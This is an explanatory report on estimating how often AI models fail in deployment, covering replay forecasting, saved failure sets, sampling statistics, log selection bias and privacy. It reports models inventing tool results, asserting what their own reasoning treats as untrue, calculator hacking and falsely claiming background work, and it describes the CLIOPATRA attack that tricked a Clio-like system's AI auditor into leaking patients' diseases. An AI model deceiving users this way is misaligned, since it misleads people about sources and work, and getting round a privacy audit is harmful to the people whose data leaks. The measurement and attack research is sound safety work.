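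A saved set is good for checking a repair because it concentrates situations where the model can go wrong. If the macro mistake happens once in 50,000 replies, a random sample of 50,000 will contain about one case, too few to compare two models. With 200 saved requests for macros, a fall from 120 failures to 20 is unmistakable. Both models also answer the same requests, so an easier batch can't explain the improvement.

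The developer has to rerun the old model on the saved prompts, because it failed on some of them by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. One run produces about 100 failures, and the developer saves those prompts. If the same model answers them again, it will fail on only about 10, which looks like a 90% improvement although nothing has changed. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the false improvement would usually be smaller.

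The failure rate on a saved set of prompts has no fixed relation to the rate in use, which is a problem for estimating frequency. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of OpenAI's saved prompts about hate and 11.4% of those about non-violent wrongdoing (helping with illegal acts that involve no violence). In real traffic, however, Williams and colleagues found that failures involving non-violent wrongdoing were nearly three times as common as those involving hate, at 31 and 11 per 100,000 replies.

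Because a saved set is weighted towards older models' mistakes, it can also miss a new model's failures entirely. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the saved prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in use, about 11 of every 100,000 replies still fell into that category.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

Deployment Simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, starts instead from a uniform sample of past conversations. AI judges grade the new model's replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast failure rate. After release, the same judges grade the model's real replies so the developer can check the forecast.

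The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The comparison with saved failures was possible only for nine kinds of forbidden content. In these categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the saved prompts predicted only 7. For example, violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Replay predicted this drop, but the failure rate on the saved prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

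Three of the saved set's six misses occurred because none of the models failed on its prompts about extremism. The set therefore predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the saved prompts score 7 of 10. If small changes are included as well, replay scores 17 of 24 and the saved prompts score 16 of 24. Replay's advantage therefore comes from large changes and from behaviour that the saved prompts don't provoke at all. Small changes are hard for any method to predict, since some are probably noise.

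Models also have trouble recognising replay as a test, which is an advantage over many conventional tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. Saved prompts should share much of this advantage if they come from real conversations.

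### Forecasting the rates themselves

Predicting how common a behaviour will be is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a given factor counts the same for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

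The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way, so the previous model's rates are enough to predict most of this pattern without replaying anything. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues tested replay against that same assumption and found no overall gain. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.66. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the number of failures that the researchers later observed, so large errors on common behaviours weigh heavily.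 Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were as follows:

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
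| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Replay did best in the top row, where false statements about tools tripled and its forecast was within 5% of the new rate. In the scoring, this success almost exactly cancels the failure in the second row, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

Replay came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a weaker defence of the method than it appears, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on those that did. But assuming no change can never predict an increase, and a team deciding whether to release a model needs warning of increases more than a good average score.

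The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved their software and registered new predictions on 20 April, still without having seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had both favoured replay. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for the behaviour in the second row as 74 instead of 267.7, and another error had weakened the estimates from saved prompts.

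Correcting the mistakes raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with previous rates and from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with saved prompts. The researchers don't treat the 0.047 result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Neither comparison had been statistically significant with the predictions from before the release.

The saved prompts did not give a rate directly, so the researchers had to estimate one for GPT-5.4 from the relationship between test scores and real rates in three earlier models. Replay came closer to the observed rate for six of the nine kinds of content. The two methods again differed most on non-violent wrongdoing, where the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000 from the saved prompts and 12.0 from replay, and the observed rate was 11.4.

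### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search, which can lead a user to believe that a figure came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

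For GPT-5.4, replay forecast that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its previous rate. The rate tripled instead, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

An error like this can arise because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the model's normal working conditions. The researchers separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. The model and the requests are then the same as in real use, so any difference in behaviour must come from the replay software or the tools. The researchers then isolated the effect of the change in requests by comparing these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had given to GPT-5.2's conversations.

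The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay conditions. If those had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this, but they haven't published a new forecast for calculator hacking to show that the correction worked.

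Changes in what users ask also matter, though less. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though updates to the model's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from the whole period of the previous model's use, and they now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

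Tools are a harder problem for AI agents, which may use them hundreds of times in one task. A developer can't let an unreleased model edit real files or send real messages to see whether it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding agents working for OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

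A judge was then shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulation had the extra material and 11.6% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulation were also close to its real rates. These results are good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because the model may use tools in ways the old records don't cover.

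### What it means to find no failures

A developer who tests a repaired model and finds no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Suppose a developer reads 3,000 randomly chosen replies and finds no dangerous medical advice. Under the rule of three, the developer can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, because a rate that high would still produce a sample with no failures about one time in 20. If the assistant writes a million replies a day, up to 1,000 of them could still be dangerous. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 replies without a failure.

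An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. If a repaired model passes all 300 saved prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%, but the result puts no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. The rule would put the upper limit on the rate of any new kind at about 0.4 per 100,000. The researchers claim only to have ruled out behaviours more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, which would mean about 20 occurrences in their sample. Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search would miss a behaviour that occurred fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. Even that limit holds only if the search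 catches every behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is that the search would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Oversampling suspicious conversations

Reading conversations at random wastes effort when failures are rare. A developer can read more of the conversations that look suspicious and still get an unbiased failure rate if every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. To do this, the developer counts each failure found as one divided by its conversation's chance of selection.

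In the invented log from the start of this report, 2,000 of 100,000 conversations fail. Of the 700 that contain apparent complaints, 200 are failures. Suppose an analyst reads half of the apparent complaints and one in 100 of the rest:

| | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Each counts as | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent complaints | 700 | 350 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| All others | 99,300 | 993 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |

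The analyst found 118 failures in 1,343 conversations, but this 8.8% rate overstates the problem. Reweighting gives the true rate of 2%, or 2,000 failures in 100,000 conversations.

The estimate isn't very precise, because each of the 18 failures in the bottom row stands for 100. The analyst could easily have found 10 or 26 by chance, which would have given a rate of 1.2% or 2.8%. A plain random sample of 1,343 conversations would have had a slightly smaller margin of error. The extra reading produced many more examples to learn from, but it didn't make the estimate more precise, since nine in ten failures in this log draw no complaint.

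Oversampling improves an estimate when the suspicious group contains most of the failures. For example, a log of a million conversations might contain 100 severe failures, and a classifier might flag 10,000 conversations that include 95 of them. An analyst who reads 2,000 of the flagged conversations would find about 19 failures. Each counts as 5, because the analyst read one in five flagged conversations, so the estimate is about 95. Reading 4,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole log would probably turn up none.

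But the analyst doesn't know that the classifier is that good. If they also find no failures in a sample of 2,000 from the 990,000 unflagged conversations, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate among them, or nearly 1,500 missed failures. Lowering that limit requires reading many more conversations that look normal.

LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a sampling method from OpenAI designed to make the search for suspicious cases cheaper. An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns that vector into a probability. LASER combines these classifiers with slower, more expensive reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. The word "recursively" suggests that it works in rounds, with the reasoning model's assessments of one batch helping the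 classifier choose the next.

LASER can direct expensive judging to a small, targeted part of a very large log, which replaying a uniform sample doesn't do. To estimate a failure rate from it, a developer would also have to record each conversation's probability of being chosen, which gets complicated if those probabilities change after every round.

### Making rare failures more common

Developers can also study a rare failure by changing the model instead of the sample of conversations. They often have a version with less safety training, which may frequently produce failures that the finished model produces once in a million replies. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended the small model Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant. They measured failure rates in blends that failed often enough to count, then extrapolated to the original model. This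 took about a thirtieth as many replies as testing the original model directly.

Reweighting works here too. If the less safe version writes a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the real model writes it once in a million, each time the less safe version writes it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Developers can calculate these weights because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

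The method can be very inaccurate if the less safe version rarely produces some of the real model's failures, because those failures will be missing from the sample and reweighting can't account for them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this in tests on computer code. Reweighting was more accurate than extending a trend for short expressions, where all the failures took the same form. For the bodies of whole functions, where failures took several forms, reweighting was sometimes far off and extending a trend was safer. Failures in open-ended conversation probably vary even more.

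### What outsiders can do with public conversations

This work is easiest for a company that has its own users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether others could use the replay method by running it on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or about 4 per 100,000. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

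That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years old. It is good enough to tell rare problems from common ones, but not to check a company's claim that it had halved a failure rate.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the same work with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, so its averages differ from the paper's. A model's private reasoning helps a judge decide whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders normally can't see it. For misaligned behaviour such as false claims about tools, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0 across the five models, and from 2.5 to 3.1 across the paper's three. The error grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

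WildChat did far worse on the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including false claims about tools and background work. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This figure is puzzling because these six make up most of the misaligned behaviours whose average error was only 3.6. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors may account for the 37. WildChat's worse results on these behaviours are unsurprising, since it consists mostly of short chats, and in 3% of the conversations sampled the user wrote only a greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

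Researchers can also use a public collection to compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97).

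Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. They also suggest that both tests may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement between them is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They could check the WildChat forecasts for OpenAI's models against real traffic, but only the other three companies could check the forecasts for their own models.

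## Which users, needs and failures the logs leave out

Even a random sample of a log covers only what people typed and what the developer let analysts read. If the missing cases differ systematically from the observed ones, the result is selection bias, and a bigger sample of the same log does not reduce it. Some people never open the assistant to ask about a need. Others stop using it, and those who stay adapt how they use it. Developers also withhold some conversations from analysts. In the conversations that remain, users don't react to many of the failures.

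### Questions that nobody asks

No log contains the questions people kept to themselves, so researchers have to ask people about them. Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman (2014), in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care*, combined 11 studies that did this in medicine. Researchers briefly interviewed clinicians after each patient visit and collected 7,012 questions, a little more than one for every two patients. The clinicians pursued 51% of their questions and found answers to 78% of those. For every 100 questions, that gives:

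| What happened | Questions |
|---|---|
| The clinician looked for an answer and found one | 40 |
| The clinician looked for an answer and found none | 11 |
| The clinician never looked | 49 |

Of the 100 questions, 60 went unanswered, and clinicians never pursued 49 of those 60. Even a complete record of their searches would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the unanswered questions. That record would show 51 questions and 11 failures, a failure rate of 22%, although 60% of all the questions went unanswered.

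The 81% is approximate. The review's 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 66% for the share of questions that clinicians pursued and 67% to 88% for the share of pursued questions that they answered. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives a range of 61% to 94%. The logs of any one search system would probably miss more, because clinicians can ask a colleague instead. The interviews also miss cases where a doctor is confidently wrong, because that doctor has no question to report.

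Clinicians' main reasons for not looking for an answer were lack of time and doubt that a useful one existed. The review covers studies published up to May 2011. An assistant that replies in seconds should make lack of time less of an obstacle, so the 81% may not apply to people who have an assistant open all day.

Doubt that a search will succeed may be harder to remove. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022) say clinicians still search for answers to less than half of their questions, and they found too little evidence to refute the belief that a search would fail. If that belief is right, the logs are missing questions the system could not have answered, which a developer would want to know about; otherwise, people need to hear that the system can help.

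### People who never arrive or do not stay

Some people's needs are missing from the logs because they don't use the assistant at all. In *Economic primitives*, a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's share of use was about twice its share of that population. Across countries, use per person was very uneven and rose strongly with GDP per person, and the gaps were not closing.

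The people who use Claude in poorer countries may not be typical of those countries either. Anthropic found that coursework made up the largest share of use where GDP per person was lowest, and suggests that early adopters there are often students or people who do technical work. Collecting more conversations from these countries would produce more homework and code, but might still reveal little about what farmers or shopkeepers there need.

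People also ask about different things in different languages. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. A weakness on that subject would be easy to miss in an English sample. Much of the research on failure signals, including Potts and Sudhof's, relies on English conversations.

Poor performance can also drive people away, which leaves fewer failures in the log. Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of 100,000 conversations in one language and in 20% of 1,000 conversations in another. The log contains 2,000 failures in the first language and 200 in the second. A developer who ranks problems by count will start with the first language, although conversations in the second are ten times as likely to fail. That failure rate may be why so few people use the assistant in the second language.

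When people try an assistant and give up, their absence from later logs affects the figures for the users who remain. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that conversations succeeded, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The difference was still about 4 points after the researchers controlled for task, model, country and type of use. They think people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but they note that they can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using it.

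Departures alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half have needs that the assistant handles well, and their conversations succeed 80% of the time. The other half's conversations succeed 60% of the time, so the average for newcomers is 70%. Six months later, 60% of the first group (300 people) and 20% of the second (100 people) are still there. Their average is 75%, although no user has learned anything and the model hasn't changed. A developer might well attribute the drop in failures to the latest update by mistake.

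### What people learn to ask

Taylor thought library users fit their questions to what they expected to get. If users of AI assistants do the same, they will stop asking for things the model has handled badly, and the log will gradually fill with requests the model can handle. This is plausible, but the best evidence on how people's requests change over time only partly supports it.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations. They took the first message of each conversation and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Please help me write a cover letter", the task is writing a cover letter, and "please help me" is wording that could go with any task. They turned each part into a vector and counted it as a new type if it was far enough from everything the same person had written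 before.

For the 2,032 most persistent users, the average number of types after *n* conversations closely followed two formulas:

types of task = 0.645 × *n* + 0.898

types of wording = 1.004 × ln(*n* + 0.768) + 0.450

This gives about 4 types of task and 2 of wording after 5 conversations, and about 14 types of task but only 3 or 4 of wording after 20. People kept bringing new types of task at a steady rate, roughly two for every three conversations, while their wording settled almost at once. Each request did become more like the few before it, but the study doesn't show people narrowing what they ask for.

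Early wording also tended to last. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For the 13 words and phrases that Zhu and colleagues tested, people who used one early were between 6 and 49 times as likely as others to use it later. The association remained in a statistical model that allows for differences between users, such as some people being more polite. But early use of "please" is itself a fixed difference between users, so the model can't fully separate the effect of the first few conversations from an existing habit.

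Users who keep wording their requests the same way may still have an unmet need that the log doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who gets a mediocre summary from a generic request and concludes that this is the best AI can do. That person has no reason to complain or rephrase, and will ask for later summaries in the same words. The exchanges will look satisfactory in the log, although a better request might have produced a much better summary.

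People can change how they write prompts when they switch to a new model. In a study of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first messages to the new model differed more in wording from their last messages to the old one than those last messages differed from one another. The weeks after a release may therefore be a good time to look for requests that people had not tried before, though the study measured only changes in wording.

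The study can't show whether people abandon tasks that fail. Testing this would require checking whether people return to a kind of task less often after a bad answer, but WildChat has no ratings or other record of success. The counts of types also include only people who had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, so they leave out anyone who tried one thing, got a poor result and left. People whose early wording varied more stayed longer, but this could be because they had more varied needs, which would give them more reasons both to vary their wording and to come back.

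### Conversations that developers set aside

Developers also leave many logged conversations out of their analyses, mostly because of privacy choices, contracts or technical limits. The table lists the main exclusions from OpenAI's replay study by Williams and colleagues and Anthropic's published Clio results. The last column is informed guesswork, since neither company gives failure rates for the conversations it left out.

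| Excluded conversations | Excluded by | Failures that may be more common there |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models | OpenAI | Errors in confidential work |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI | Bad advice on matters people want no record of |
| Chats with file attachments | OpenAI | Misread tables, overlooked clauses in contracts |
| Business accounts | Both | Errors involving company documents and internal tools |
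| Traffic from software built on the models | Both | The same error repeated in automated work that nobody reads |
| Topics with very few conversations or accounts | Anthropic | Failures in unusual tasks or among small groups |

OpenAI's study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of its GPT-5 models, so it leaves out what users of other versions saw. Williams and colleagues state that their rates are most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic". What Anthropic excludes depends on the purpose of the analysis. For internal safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues dropped the minimum group sizes and added some traffic from outside software, but they did not publish results from that traffic. Anthropic's more recent reports on how people use Claude do cover traffic from outside software.

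An analyst who knows how many conversations are missing can work out how much they could matter. Suppose 70% of conversations are visible and 2% of those fail. If *h* is the failure rate among the hidden 30%, the overall rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × *h*

The overall failure rate is between 1.4%, if no hidden conversation fails, and 31.4%, if all of them do. Without further assumptions, no number of visible conversations can narrow that range.

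Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption that the analyst should state. For example, if the hidden conversations fail at least as often as the visible ones but no more than five times as often, the overall failure rate is between 2% and 4.4%. Reporting 2% for the whole product assumes that both groups fail at the same rate, which is doubtful when the hidden conversations contain most of the contracts and spreadsheets.

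### Failures that draw no reaction

Among the conversations an analyst can read, the failures that users mark are a biased selection, and many failures are invisible. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and 5% of them fail. Users rate 5% of the failures and 1% of the successes, and their ratings are always correct:

| | Answers | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
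| Successes | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |

Failures make up 250 of the 1,200 ratings, or 21%, about four times the true rate. If the developer then redesigns the rating button and satisfied users become twice as likely to press it, the ratings will include 1,900 successes and the share of failures will drop to 12%. The product will seem much better, though only the button has changed. Reweighting can correct this if the developer knows how likely each kind of answer is to get a rating, but finding that out means checking a random sample of unrated answers.

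People have fewer chances to react when they use agents. In a later report on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session had one message from a person. If a writer in a single-message session dislikes a paragraph and fixes it by hand or starts a new session, the log of the original session will contain no sign of dissatisfaction.

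When businesses build Claude into their own software, people often have even less chance to react to its answers. In 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automated, meaning that Claude did the task with little human involvement, compared with about 50% of use in its own chat product. Anthropic found that the automated share of business use had fallen sharply by February 2026, but these tasks still tended to need less human involvement than chat did.

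The Excel macro in Sheahan's example deleted whole rows, and even a fault that damaging could go unnoticed with nobody watching. If an agent had run the macro overnight as one step in a longer job, every command would have finished without an error. Someone might discover the missing rows weeks later and restore them from a backup, but none of that would appear in the agent's record.

The agents in OpenAI's replay study worked for the company's own staff, who may well give clearer instructions and notice mistakes sooner than most customers. It is therefore doubtful that these records reflect how agents fail elsewhere.

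### Reaching the missing cases

The most direct way to learn about needs that users never type is to ask people about them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey that invited a random sample of Claude users, and it linked about 9,700 replies to records of how each person used Claude. When asked what work AI would never be able to do, respondents most often described work that depends on judgement and on knowing the situation. They also mentioned building trust and managing others. Such beliefs may keep people from asking AI for help, and a developer can test whether the beliefs are correct.

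In one possible example, managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions in the logs. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude for tasks other than management. That could indicate an unmet need, although managers may also have been more willing than others to answer the survey.

Although people were invited at random, those who replied were not representative. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, because a handful of sessions gives a poor picture of how someone uses Claude. This makes unmet needs harder to find, since it removes many of the people for whom Claude was least useful.

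Interviews with people who have left would fill part of that gap. Cost need not be an obstacle, because Anthropic has used an AI interviewer with 81,000 people, though they were all Claude users. A harder problem is that most former users may not reply. If a developer writes to 1,000 of them, 100 reply, and 40 of those say they left because of bad answers, the share of the 1,000 who left for that reason could be anywhere from 4% (if none of the other 900 did) to 94% (if they all did). The replies can still reveal reasons for leaving that the developer had not thought of. Former users may not remember the exchange that put them off, so it helps to ask soon after they stop.

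Testers with assigned tasks can make requests that users have stopped making or never made. A developer could have people work through tasks from the survey answers, in languages with few users, and check the results against known answers. Researchers once tested library desks in a similar way, by sending students with prepared questions. Such tests can expose failures that an ordinary user wouldn't notice, but they don't measure how many people need the task. Testers are also likely to persist where an ordinary user would give up, and they bring their own habits in how they ask. Zhu and colleagues recommend recording those habits before a study begins, for example by asking people to show how they normally use an assistant.

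A small panel of people who agree to share everything can show more of what happens between a need and its outcome. Members could let researchers read their temporary chats and attachments, and report later whether the advice worked. They could also keep a diary of questions they thought of but didn't ask, which is close to what the researchers did with clinicians, though keeping a diary may prompt people to ask more. A panel is also too small to find rare failures. If 500 people share 20 conversations each and none goes badly wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three.

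Panels are also limited to users who consent. In the example with 30% of conversations hidden, suppose the developer checked a random 300 of those and found 12 failures, or 4%. The estimate for the whole product would be 2.6%, give or take about 0.7 percentage points, which is much narrower than a range of 30 points. But if the users behind half of the hidden conversations refused, the sample would describe only the other half, and the overall rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. The people who refuse may also be the ones with the most sensitive conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had the same worry about the conversations people volunteered for WildChat.

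## What the practice costs users in privacy

To fill the gaps in a log, a developer has to collect more data from users or read more of what they wrote. The most informative conversations are often the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

### Why failed requests can reveal more

A tenant's first message, asking how much notice to give, could have come from almost anyone. After a wrong answer, the tenant might add that the landlord is a particular housing association, that the lease ends in March, and that they are moving because of a separation. It is sensible to add these details to get a better answer, but each one narrows the group of people who could have written the messages. Suppose the town has 20,000 tenants, of whom 1 in 20 rents from that landlord, 1 in 12 has a lease ending in March and 1 in 40 is separating. If these facts are independent, the group shrinks from 20,000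 to 1,000, then to about 83, then to about 2.

Failed requests also tend to be unusual. Training data includes thousands of pancake recipes, so an assistant is more likely to fail on questions about a rare disease or one small employer's software. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of raw conversations with Claude contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. They did not separate failed conversations from successful ones, but the share is probably higher among failed ones.

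### The AOL release of 2006

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries, with each user's name replaced by a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, examined hundreds of searches made under one of those numbers over three months, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men". According to a passage from their article quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006), the user had also looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a named subdivision of the same county, and several people with the surname Arnold. This led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

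She could be identified because the same number linked her queries, though no single query identified her. Someone who identified her could also have drawn false conclusions about her health, since she often looked up her friends' illnesses.

AOL could have deleted the numbers too, but then nobody could have linked queries from the same person, and a failed search followed by a rephrasing would have looked like two unrelated searches. *Differentially Private Search Log Sanitization with Optimal Output Utility* (2011) describes the same problem with a later method, which published only totals and so made the data useless for studying how people behave. The problem is worse with an assistant, because the messages in a conversation are already linked and most failure signals depend on reading them in order.

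### How Clio removes private details

Anthropic's Clio was designed to let analysts study conversations without reading them. It works in five steps:

1. **Summaries.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.
2. **Clusters.** The program turns each summary into a vector and groups similar ones.
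3. **Minimum sizes.** It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition matters because one person can have a hundred conversations about the same illness.
4. **Descriptions.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those that fail. A grade of 3, for details that narrow the field to a few thousand people, is acceptable.

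To test whether the clusters were accurate, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The topics in the first set averaged nearly 1,000 chats each, so the test shows that Clio can recover common subjects but gives little evidence about whether it can find needs that only a handful of people have.

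The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations:

| Stage | Share containing private details |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries | about 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | none |

An AI auditor also did this grading. It had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of them descriptions to which the researchers had added invented private details. But the auditor assesses only the text itself and does not combine harmless details with outside information, as the reporters did with Thelma Arnold.

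The summaries can also omit failures. People who checked 200 of them found 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the requests. If an assistant fails at the third of five tasks, the failure may be lost at the first step, when the conversation is summarized.

These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, the company drops the audit and the size thresholds, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees have access, and in some cases they have then read the underlying conversations. The company tells users about this version in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page in its privacy centre.

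### An attack on Clio, and Anthropic's reply

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to extract one person's medical condition from a system like Clio. They built a local copy and filled it with public WildChat conversations and a synthetic conversation from an imaginary patient. They then added conversations they had written so that the system would group them with the patient's and include the patient's details in the group's published description.

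With Claude models running the system and 1,000 chats in the sample, an attacker who knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease for 39 of 100 patients. A language model guessing from those facts alone did so for 22. In another version of the attack, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when a description revealed the disease. These answers were always right, and they covered 26% of patients when the sample had 1,000 chats, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000.

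The result for Clio's audit is more worrying. Across four families of models, 163 descriptions had given away a patient's disease. The AI auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top grade. Its stated reasons were that age and gender are common facts and that the text contained no names.

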